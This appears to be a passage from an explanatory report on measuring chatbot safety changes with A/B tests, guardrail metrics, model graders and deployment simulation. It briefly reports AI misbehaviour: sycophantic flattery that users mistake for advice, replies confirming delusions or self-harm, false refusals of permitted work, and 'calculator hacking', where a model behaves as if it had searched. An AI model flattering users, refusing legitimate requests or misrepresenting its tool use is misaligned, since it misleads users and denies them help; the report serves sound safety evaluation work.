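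In its own experiment, the company would see harmful replies fall however many people left for other products, because it would count only the conversations on its own. A drop in return visits might be the only sign that people were leaving. None of the studies above measured how often people switch products after a refusal, so the size of this effect is unknown. Still, the possibility is a good reason to keep tracking engagement during a safety experiment.

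### What engagement data can still show

A company can use engagement data to find where a safety change had an effect, then use other evidence to judge whether the effect was good. The simplest way to locate the effect is to split users by how much they chatted before the experiment. In the opening example, the safeguard cuts use by two-thirds among heavy users and leaves it unchanged among everyone else, while the faulty filter cuts use by 5.5% in both groups.

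The company needs to group people by how much they chatted before the experiment. If it instead compared people who chatted for more than two hours a day during the test, it would find none in the treatment group, because the safeguard would have reduced them all to one hour.

Even a fall in engagement confined to heavy users could be bad. Some of them may be programmers, novelists or disabled people who rely on the chatbot for everyday tasks. The company would need to know what these users had been doing with the chatbot before it could say that the safeguard had protected them. It could, for example, have a model grader label a sample of their conversations.

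Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at session length together with the number of people who use the product. If sessions get longer while fewer people use it, the product has probably become harder to stop using once someone starts. If both rise, the change is more likely to have helped users, although the experiments on sycophancy suggest that flattery could also raise both.

Companies can also ask a small random sample of users how long they had wanted to chat and compare the answers with how long they actually chatted. Users of the table's moreish chatbot want 5 exchanges but have 10. This gap can help diagnose a problem, but it is a poor target because a company could eliminate it by driving all its users away. The measure also relies on users knowing what is good for them, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook flattery for objective advice.

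Break reminders are a more direct test of whether people are continuing a conversation on impulse. Someone who still has something to gain will usually continue after a reminder, while someone continuing on impulse may stop. If many people leave right after a reminder, they were probably continuing on impulse. A company could show reminders at random and compare how many more people leave because of them in, say, roleplay and homework help.

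Goodbyes could provide a similar signal without interrupting anyone. De Freitas and colleagues found them in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. If people in the treatment group sent more messages after saying goodbye than those in the control group, the new version might be making it harder to leave.

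## How should guardrail metrics for a safety change be designed?

Engagement data can't show whether a safety change did good, so a company has to measure the change's effect on harm and its downsides directly. To judge the stricter self-harm filter from the earlier example in a live experiment, the company needs a metric for harm, a metric for the filter's downsides, some evidence of how users are doing, and checks that the experiment ran properly.

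### Harm and cost

The basic harm metric is the prevalence of undesired responses. A company can calculate it per conversation or per user, and the two can give different results. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives 1,000 people one bad conversation each, and another gives 10 people 100 bad conversations each. The rate per conversation is the same. The first version affects 100 times as many people, but the second may be more dangerous, since a delusion that a chatbot confirms every day is probably harder to give up than one it confirms once. Reporting both the share of users with at least one undesired response and the share with five or more would show the difference between the two versions.

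Counting users also makes the statistics simpler, because the experiment assigned users, not individual conversations, to groups. One person's conversations tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. If each user has 20 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the true standard error is √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7, times the one calculated by treating all conversations as independent.

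People who chat less have fewer chances to receive an undesired response. If a stricter filter annoys users so much that they chat half as often, the share of users who receive an undesired response will fall even if the responses are no better. The company should therefore also track the rate of undesired responses per conversation as a cross-check. It should count severe cases separately too. If mild cases fell from 900 to 700 while severe ones rose from 100 to 200, the total would still fall by 10%.

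The main choice in measuring false refusals, the downside of a safety change, is the denominator. In the earlier example, the stricter filter added 800 false refusals per million conversations, an increase of only 0.08 percentage points. But among the 20,000 conversations about suicide that had a good draft reply, false refusals rose from 1% to 5%. An average over all traffic hides this because most people never mention suicide.

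Anthropic faced the same problem with filters that block help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

A metric for lost helpfulness also needs to include replies that are worse without being refusals. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Because those users still got an answer, a count of refusals would have missed the drop in quality. Anthropic counts these "fallbacks" separately, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut them by about 85% in testing. Since that update loosened a restriction, fallbacks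 were the success metric and missed harm was the guardrail. Anthropic wrote that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content, but gave no rate.

In June, Anthropic had done the reverse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a tighter cybersecurity filter that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless coding requests more often, but didn't say by how much. In each announcement, it quantified the improvement but described the guardrail only in words.

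### Surveys and data-quality checks

Some of the most important outcomes never appear in the logs, such as the harm to relationships in the earlier experiments on flattery. A company could ask a random sample of users in both groups a few survey questions, such as whether they got the help they needed or how lonely they have felt.

Surveys are imprecise, however. Suppose 2,000 people in each group answer and about half of them say they got the help they needed. The standard error of the difference is then 1.6 points, so the survey could easily miss a fall of 2 points. Nonresponse can also bias the result. If people whom the filter refused are too annoyed to answer, the treatment group will look more satisfied than it is. The company can check for this by comparing response rates between the groups.

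Designers should make the same comparison between groups at every step where data can go missing. The head count described earlier catches missing users but not missing labels, which can occur because the model graders that label conversations sometimes refuse to grade the worst ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a public test of the company's filters, its automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. If a grader skips the most disturbing conversations in an experiment, the harm metric will be too low. If the treatment also changes the number of such conversations, the comparison between groups will be wrong too.

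### Where engagement belongs

A company could use engagement as a success metric, as a guardrail that can block a launch, or as a diagnostic that is never the sole basis for a decision.

Recommendation systems often take the first approach. *AgentX (2026)* describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, uses AI agents to propose, code and A/B test changes to its recommendations. A bad result on a guardrail metric can block a launch, and one of the reported successes is a 0.561% increase in the time users spend in the app. If a chatbot used this arrangement, the earlier safeguard for very long sessions would count as a failure, because it was meant to reduce time spent.

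Making engagement a guardrail has almost the same effect, since a limit on how far use may fall would block the same safeguard. Guardrails often block changes in practice. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* reports that they trigger rollbacks in 42% of experiments at Spotify.

The best case for a veto is that a bad restriction drives people away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested whether refusals do this, using public chat logs from 15 models. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer an almost identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of these, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

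These results support tracking engagement, but not letting a drop in it block a safety change by itself. In one of the six unclear cases, the estimate suggested that users sent more messages after a refusal, and Kireyev traced this to persistent users trying the refused request again. More messages can therefore be a sign of frustration. The study also covers only the rest of the same conversation, so it can't show whether people abandoned the product. And it focuses on risky prompts without separating false refusals from correct ones, which matters because losing messages isn't a problem when a chatbot has rightly declined to help someone with a poisoning.

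For a safety change, engagement works best as a diagnostic, as described earlier. If a bad restriction is driving people away, the false-refusal rate or the survey should show it, so those metrics, rather than engagement, can be used to block the change.

### Two tests that can disagree

Schultzberg describes two ways to test a guardrail metric. In an inferiority test, the change passes unless there is evidence that the treatment group did worse. In a non-inferiority test, the change passes only if there is evidence that any worsening is smaller than the non-inferiority margin.

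For a metric such as false refusals, where lower is better, a change passes the non-inferiority test if

(p_T − p_C) + 1.645 × SE < margin

Here p_T and p_C are the rates in the treatment and control groups, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, the largest worsening reasonably compatible with the data.

Suppose 2.0% of conversations in the control group and 2.3% in the treatment group contain a false refusal. Each group has 100,000 users with one conversation each, and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The standard error is 0.065 points, so the upper bound is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.065, or about 0.41 points. This is below the margin, so the change passes.

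The same change fails an inferiority test. The lower bound is 0.3 − 0.107, or about 0.19 points, so false refusals have almost certainly risen. In a smaller experiment with the same two rates, both verdicts would be reversed:

| Users per group | Lower bound (points) | Upper bound (points) | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.77 | 1.37 | Passes | Fails |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | 0.64 | Passes | Fails |
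| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.41 | Fails | Passes |

A non-inferiority test is much better suited to safety than an inferiority test, which lets a company get a risky change through by running a small experiment. A non-inferiority test is harder to pass with a small experiment, but it can require a very large number of users when the harm is rare.

Companies often report the weaker kind of result. For example, OpenAI reported no increase in bad self-harm replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic announced that a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points was "not statistically significant" in 5,000 conversations. A filter placed over a model can only add refusals, so what matters is how many it adds. Anthropic's rise amounts to 19 conversations. If the filter caused all 19 and no others, the upper bound on its extra refusals is about 0.56 percentage points, and the filter would have failed a test with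 a margin of 0.5 percentage points.

Inferiority tests can be useful because they need no margin. Most teams at Spotify start with them, but Schultzberg writes that almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

### Setting the margin

Schultzberg argues that much of the benefit of a non-inferiority test comes from having to choose a margin, because a team then has to say how much of one thing it would give up for another. Converting the margin into a number of affected conversations helps with this choice. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 50,000 extra false refusals daily.

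A harm metric needs a margin well below its current rate, because a margin that suits one metric can be far too loose for another. A margin of 0.5 percentage points might be tolerable for false refusals, where it would allow a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. But if 0.01% of conversations contain an undesired response, the same margin would let that rate rise to 0.51%, about fifty times as high.

Anthropic used a form of margin when it tuned its chemical-weapons filters. The researchers first capped the increase in false positives at 0.5 points on a public set of longer conversations and 5 points on a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. This order is sensible because people have to debate how many extra false positives are acceptable before anyone has a favourite version. However, a cap on a measured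 rate is weaker than a non-inferiority test, which also allows for sampling error.

Small losses can also add up over repeated launches, as in the earlier example of creeping sycophancy. Ten launches that each add the full margin of 0.5 points would raise false refusals from 2% to 7%. The test makes this extreme case less likely, because with a 95% bound, a change that truly adds 0.5 points passes only 5% of the time. But in an experiment with 100,000 users per group, a change that truly adds 0.3 points passes more than 90% of the time, and ten such changes would raise false refusals from 2% to 5%.

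One remedy is an annual budget for losses across all launches. The company might allow 1 point of extra false refusals a year and subtract each launch's estimated loss. These estimates will tend to be too low, because a change is more likely to pass when chance has made its loss look small. The comparison with a much older version, suggested earlier, would reveal losses that the estimates missed.

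### Combining several metrics into one decision

With several metrics, a company needs a rule for what to do when some improve and others get worse. Spotify uses one that Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out in full. The company ships a change only if all four of these conditions hold:

- At least one success metric is significantly better.
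- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
- No metric is significantly worse. This is an inferiority test, which Spotify applies to all success and guardrail metrics and to some others, such as crashes.
- No data-quality test has found a problem with the experiment.

Analysts usually make each test stricter when they run several, because more tests mean more chances of a false positive. This is right for success metrics, since an improvement in any one of them is enough to count as a success. To keep the overall false-positive rate at α with S success metrics, Spotify tests each one at α/S.

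Guardrails work differently because a change must pass all of them to ship. If a change truly worsens one guardrail by more than its margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail's test by luck. Requiring it to pass nine other tests as well can only lower its chance of shipping. So the company can test each guardrail at the ordinary 5% level, however many there are.

Each extra guardrail lowers the overall statistical power of the experiment, because it gives a good change another chance to fail. Suppose there are one success metric and four guardrails, each tested with 80% power. If the metrics are independent, a good change will pass all five tests only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With ten guardrails, it would pass all the guardrail tests only 11% of the time.

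Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable false negative rate, β, among the tests. With G guardrails, the rate for each test is β/(G + 1), where the extra 1 accounts for the success metrics. In the example, 20% divided by five is 4%, so each test needs 96% power, which requires nearly twice as many users as 80% power. In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the full rule approved good changes 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them.

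Low power can lead a music company to reject a good feature and lose some listening, but when a chatbot company wrongly rejects a good safeguard, people remain exposed to harm. Adding guardrails without running larger experiments makes safety improvements harder to ship, even though it may look cautious.

The change with 2.3% false refusals would fail Spotify's third condition, the inferiority test, despite passing the non-inferiority test, because the increase was statistically significant. In a large enough experiment, almost any real tightening will produce a statistically significant increase in false refusals. If the company has already agreed to accept an increase of up to 0.5 points in exchange for less harm, an inferiority test on the same metric can reject a change that stays within that limit. The test makes more sense for things the change was never supposed to affect, such as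 crashes or undesired responses on unrelated subjects.

### Correcting a model grader's errors

A company can't read every conversation, so it estimates harm by having a model grader label a random sample from each group against the written behaviour policy. Human reviewers then label a smaller set to measure how often the grader is wrong.

Two numbers describe the grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly undesired responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the share of responses that the grader flags is

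p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the standard correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* recommends it for model graders.

The correction matters most when undesired responses are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are undesired, a rate of 0.1%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 undesired responses and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. The flagged rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are false.

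If a safety change halved the true rate to 0.05%, the flagged rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%. A company that looked only at flagged rates would see a 4% reduction when the true reduction was 50%.

The formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% only if the company knows the grader's specificity very precisely. If specificity were actually 99.1% and the company used 99%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Human reviewers would have to label about 38,000 acceptable responses to estimate specificity to within 0.1 percentage points.

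It is usually cheaper to have people read every response the grader flags, which in the example means reading 1,089 responses instead of 100,000. They would confirm that 90 are bad, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 100. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a response came from. The company still has to estimate how many bad responses the grader misses, for instance by also having people read some that it almost flagged.

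Comparing two versions adds another risk, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used exam questions with known answers to study what happens when analysts measure a grader's accuracy once and apply the same correction to two models. On biology questions, the shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. One of the graders had been much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other.

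A safety change could easily cause this by making replies sound more cautious without making them safer. If the new tone raises the grader's specificity from 99% to 99.1%, the flagged rate falls by 0.1 points, and with a shared correction, undesired responses would appear to have vanished. Fiedler recommends checking the grader's accuracy separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, which in an experiment requires human labels from both groups.

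### Running a filter silently first

The counterfactual logging described earlier runs a stricter filter silently in the control group. A company can do the same on all its live traffic, which engineers call a shadow deployment, and learn much about the filter's downsides before it blocks anyone. Kireyev points out that an A/B test of refusals may require the company to deliberately answer risky requests that its policy would otherwise refuse. A shadow deployment avoids this problem.

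Anthropic tested a later version of its filters in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would have refused 0.05% of queries and compares this with the 0.38% from 2025. The extra computation required fell from 23.7% to about 1%, according to Anthropic.

The comparison of refusal rates overstates the improvement. The 2025 figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, with a different model and different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 0.073% on live traffic for a previous-generation system. Compared with that system, the new filter cut refusals by about a third, not 87%. An intermediate design had an even lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run.

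The breadth of the rules also matters. In 2025, the same method with a different set of rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude traffic. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports what the filter was designed to detect.

The flagged share includes correct catches as well as false refusals, so the filter could add at most 0.05% in false refusals. People would need to read a sample of the flagged queries to estimate the actual number. A silent run also can't show how users would react to a refusal, whether by rephrasing, giving up or going elsewhere. Only an experiment in which the filter blocks replies can measure that.

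Silent runs are also useful for finding bugs. *Mechanizing the User's Eye (2026)* describes a monitor for an AI agent's output, with a rule that flagged repeated boilerplate text. On the first day of the silent run, the rule wrongly flagged star ratings, which about ten of the agent's sources repeated for legitimate reasons. The false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed it the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. That is good evidence that the false alarms had stopped, but it doesn't show that the monitor would have caught a real problem.

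A silent filter that only records doesn't change users' answers, unlike a hidden restriction. Fable 5 launched with limits on helping people develop advanced language models, and Anthropic did not tell users when those limits applied. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That was less than the 0.05% for the weapons filter, but the limits still caused a backlash. Anthropic later apologised and made them visible, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Even when the average rate is low, a restriction can repeatedly affect the same few people, which is especially bad for them if they don't know why their answers are worse.

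### Fixing the plan in advance

A company with dozens of metrics can almost always find one that supports the decision it wanted to make, so it should write down the metrics, their margins, the grader and the length of the experiment before anyone sees results. The developers of the agent monitor similarly fixed the rules for excluding unusual days before reading the data, so they couldn't drop a day because it looked bad.

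The plan also has to specify when the experiment can stop. If a team runs an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference about 19% of the time when none exists. Sequential tests fix this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues used sequential tests for deterioration and data quality, but tested success and guardrail metrics only once, at the planned end. This suits safety changes well because the company can stop early if the treatment seems to be hurting people, but can't stop early to declare it safe.

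Not every bad result should stop a launch automatically. A workable plan has three tiers of response. Some results block the launch, some escalate the decision to a named person who must give written reasons, and some only need watching. For the stricter self-harm filter, a plan might look like this:

| Evidence | Test | If it looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| User counts, missing logs, ungraded conversations | Data-quality checks | Block until the team finds the cause |
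| Undesired responses on self-harm | Must be significantly lower | Block |
| False refusals in permitted conversations about suicide | Non-inferiority, margin of 2 points | Block |
| Undesired responses on other subjects | Inferiority | Escalate |
| Users who say they got the help they needed | Inferiority | Escalate |
| One confirmed severe case, or a tester's objection | None | Escalate |
| Return rate and session length, split by earlier use | Inferiority | Watch |

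The filter in the example raised false refusals in those conversations by 4 points, so this plan would block it. The team could then try a threshold between the old and new ones.

Few metrics have an automatic veto in this plan, which keeps the statistical power of the whole decision from falling too far. The middle tier is for serious evidence that no test can settle. Under such a plan, someone at OpenAI would have had to answer the testers' doubts about HH in writing before the launch. A single confirmed case of a chatbot encouraging a suicide would also go directly to that person, even if the harm metric had not changed.

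## Can an A/B test show that a new version is no less safe?

An A/B test can show that a new version is no less safe, but for the most serious harms it usually needs millions of users in each group. Smaller tests contain so few undesired responses that a real increase is hard to tell from chance. OpenAI has reported online results on such harms since November 2025, and in several cases its offline evaluations showed changes in the opposite direction.

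### How rare are the conversations that matter?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people use ChatGPT while in serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have a conversation with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Among a million weekly users, that is about 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people, with some overlap.

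To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, reviewed them with outside experts, and ran a system to flag matching conversations. Because the rates are so low, wrongly flagging just 0.07% of users would roughly double the count for psychosis and mania. OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and it warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

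Bad replies are also hard to identify. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in these conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

The company measured the effect of its October 2025 update both in live traffic and on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations in each category. The last column below converts its test scores into falls in the failure rate:

| Category | Users per week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall in undesired responses, hard tests |
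|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% |

Both measures indicate that the update helped a lot. However, the company was also adding other safeguards during the period covered by the live figure for self-harm, so the new model may not account for all of that improvement.

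The first two columns of figures cover all people and messages showing signs of distress, whether ChatGPT replied well or badly. Undesired responses are rarer. If one in 15 of the users who talk about suicidal plans receives an undesired response in a week, that is 0.01% of all users. The true share may be lower, because the updated model failed only 9% of the self-harm tests, which OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

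### How many users does a test need?

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_C(1 − p_C) + p_T(1 − p_T)] / (p_T − p_C)²

Here p_C and p_T are the rates in the control and treatment groups. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84.

If a harm affects 0.15% of users and a new version raises it by a fifth, to 0.18%, the term in square brackets is 0.0033 and the difference squared is 0.00000009. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by (1.645 + 0.84)², or about 6.2, gives 226,000 users per group. If the harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, detecting the same relative rise takes 3.4 million users per group.

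Showing that a new version is no less safe is a slightly different task, since it requires a non-inferiority test. If the margin is a 20% rise and the new version is in fact exactly as safe as the old one, the formula needs p_C in place of p_T inside the square brackets. The answers are similar:

| Share of users affected | Users per group to detect a 20% rise | Users per group to rule out a 20% rise |
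|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 226,000 | 206,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.4 million | 3.1 million |

In both rows, a test that can detect the rise will have about 340 affected users in the control group and 410 in the treatment group. A company that wants this much evidence from live users therefore has to let the harm happen several hundred times, including about 70 cases that would not have occurred under the old version.

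Large improvements are much easier to confirm. If a new version cut the 1-in-10,000 harm by 65%, about the reduction OpenAI estimated for self-harm in October 2025, 200,000 users per group would be enough to detect the change. An experiment of that size could show that a big safety fix worked but have little chance of detecting a later update that undid part of it.

### Why "no increase observed" is not "no increase"

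With 100,000 users per group and a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, the control group will have about 10 cases. If the new version raises the rate of harm by 20%, the treatment group will have about 12. The test would detect this rise only about 11% of the time, and even a doubling only about half the time.

An interval makes the weakness visible. When cases are rare, an approximate 95% upper bound on the ratio of the two rates is

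(b / a) × exp(1.645 × √(1/a + 1/b))

where a is the number of cases in the control group, b is the number in the treatment group, and the groups are the same size. If each group has 10 cases, the bound is 2.1, so the new version could be twice as harmful. If each has 1,000 cases, the bound is 1.08. A company could truthfully report "no increase" in both situations, but only in the second has it ruled out an increase of more than 8%.

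If reviewers find no undesired responses in a random sample of n conversations, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were that high, a sample of that size would contain no undesired responses only about 5% of the time. For a sample of 10,000 conversations, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 3,000 undesired responses a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every undesired response. If they miss some, the true limit is higher.

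### Getting more from the same experiment

One option is to analyse only the conversations that a change could affect. How much this helps depends on which conversations the company can leave out.

Restricting the analysis to people who talk about suicide removes almost only users who would have scored zero on the metric. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the company would need 4,700 such people per group, but it would still have to recruit about 3.1 million users to find them. The experiment would be almost as large, though the company would have far fewer conversations to label. It has to select these people by what they wrote before the new version replied, because a warmer model might lead more users to mention suicide.

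The gain is larger when analysts can leave out cases that would have happened under both versions. The stricter self-harm filter from the earlier example cuts missed harm from 400 to 200 per million conversations. The 200 cases that both filters miss add noise to the comparison but no information about the change. With counterfactual logging, analysts can look only at conversations where the filters disagree, which reduces the number of users needed by about two-thirds. This is harder with a retrained model, because nearly all its replies differ in wording from the old model's.

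Reviewers can also sample more heavily from conversations that are likely to contain undesired responses. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 undesired responses, and reviewers have time to read 20,000 conversations. A simple random sample will contain about two of the 100, and the estimated total will have a standard error of about 70. If a classifier flags 10,000 conversations that contain 90 of the 100, reviewers could read all of those and a random 10,000 of the rest. They would count each undesired response in the second batch as 99, because each conversation read there represents 99. The standard error falls to about 31. Most of the remaining error comes from the undesired responses that the classifier missed, so reading only the flagged conversations would be a mistake.

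Heavier sampling makes labelling more efficient, but it can't add cases that didn't occur during the experiment. The company needs more users or a longer test to get more cases. A four-week test can collect up to four times as many affected users as a one-week test, though fewer if the same people are affected every week. A very large control group also helps, and is easy to get when most users are on the old version anyway. With 99 control users for each treatment user, ruling out a 20% rise in the 1-in-10,000 harm takes 1.6 million people in the treatment group instead of 3.1 million.

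The standard method of variance reduction does little for rare harms. Analysts use each user's behaviour before the experiment to predict that user's outcome, then subtract the predicted part. If the correlation between the earlier behaviour and the outcome is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². Minutes of use might have a correlation of 0.7 with earlier use, which would cut the variance by about half. But almost nobody receives an undesired self-harm response in either period, so the correlation may be 0.1 or less, which would cut the variance by at most 1%.

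### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is the most candid of the published examples. The company had tested two models: Instant, the more conversational one, and Thinking, which adapts how long it reasons to each question. It compared each with its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, as OpenAI described:

| Model and category | Offline evaluation | Online experiment |
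|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

The two methods agree on direction in only two of the four rows. Chance could easily explain the disagreement over Instant and mental health. It is less likely to explain the one over Thinking and emotional reliance, where OpenAI had high confidence in the online result. Both of those findings may be right, since Thinking probably was better than its predecessor in ordinary conversations but still failed often in the hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* lists Thinking's score on those hard conversations as 0.785, against 0.945 for Instant.

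On self-harm, the online results for GPT-5.1 were neutral for Instant and better for Thinking, both with low confidence. OpenAI said it would keep measuring after launch to get a more precise signal and decide whether it needed further safeguards, such as sending some conversations to a safer model. Measurements after launch cover far more conversations, but there is no control group once everyone has the new version.

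OpenAI's later *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, both on fixed test conversations and in new "dynamic" evaluations, where a simulated user responds to whatever the model says. OpenAI also reviewed replies during its online experiment and "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". Like the earlier card, this one gives no count of cases, group size or interval, and it also omits the level of confidence. OpenAI promised to investigate why the evaluations and the experiment gave different results.

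Five months later, OpenAI made almost the same statement and the same promise about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose poor result in simulations came up earlier. The scores for previous models put it in context:

| Model | Self-harm replies that broke policy, dynamic test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% |
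| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% |

On the dynamic test, the August model was safer than the May one but lost more than half of June's improvement. On the fixed self-harm conversations, there was no real difference between the August model (0.934) and the June model (0.937). The fixed test grades only the last reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from OpenAI's past models. In the dynamic test, the model's own replies shape the conversation, and all of them are graded. This suggests that the August model's problem was in how it handled long exchanges.

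An experiment on all users could easily miss such a problem. If long, adversarial exchanges account for 5% of undesired self-harm responses in live traffic, tripling the failure rate in those exchanges would raise the total by only 10%. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 users, the company would need about 13 million users per group to detect that increase.

The safeguards around the model may also explain the disparity. OpenAI runs these evaluations on the model alone, but live users are also protected by measures such as filters and routing, which might have stopped the extra failures in the simulations from reaching anyone.

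Offline scores have sampling error too. On extremism, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 and its predecessor 0.943, and OpenAI called the difference not significant. All six scores in that category are multiples of 1/53, so the test set probably has 53 conversations and the two models' scores differ by two conversations. In the first scores OpenAI published for users under 18, the eating disorders score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, and the company again reported no significant difference. A gap that large would normally be significant if the test set had more than about 50 conversations.

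OpenAI updated its models again in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) keeps the dynamic mental health tests and the evaluations for under-18s, and adds a test called MentalHealthBench. Online experiments are particularly weak for teenagers. If one user in ten is under 18, an experiment needs ten times as many users overall to measure a harm to teenagers as precisely as the same harm in everyone. More targeted tests are a practical alternative, and outsiders can run them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections got worse after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August.

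Anthropic's live-traffic figures, described earlier, do not show whether a new model gives more harmful replies than the one it replaced. The figures for its weapons filters measure refusals, and its study of disempowering conversations had no randomised comparison between versions.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

The number of cases in an experiment is limited by how many people happen to have a dangerous conversation while it runs. A company can get around this limit by reusing conversations that have already happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the full procedure for the replay method outlined earlier, which they call deployment simulation:

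1. Choose messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the model graders and count each kind of undesired response. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how common it will be after launch.
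5. After launch, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step makes the method unusually easy to check. The researchers tested it on four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deceiving users about tool use. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the live results.

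They compared these forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Of the 13 forbidden-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a launch, replaying predicted the direction of 12 correctly (92%), while the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%), about as accurate as a coin toss. With only 13 cases, the true accuracy of the hard prompts could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

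Testing on hard prompts can give misleading results because a new model may fix the old failures while introducing new ones elsewhere. Such tests also give every situation equal weight, though some may be very common among real users and others very rare.

The forecasts of exact rates were less accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.5 and sometimes by much more. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of the big errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

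For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were also no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They were closer to the truth in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying is therefore good at warning of large changes, but its forecasts are routinely off by 50%, so they can't establish that a new version is within 20% of the old one.

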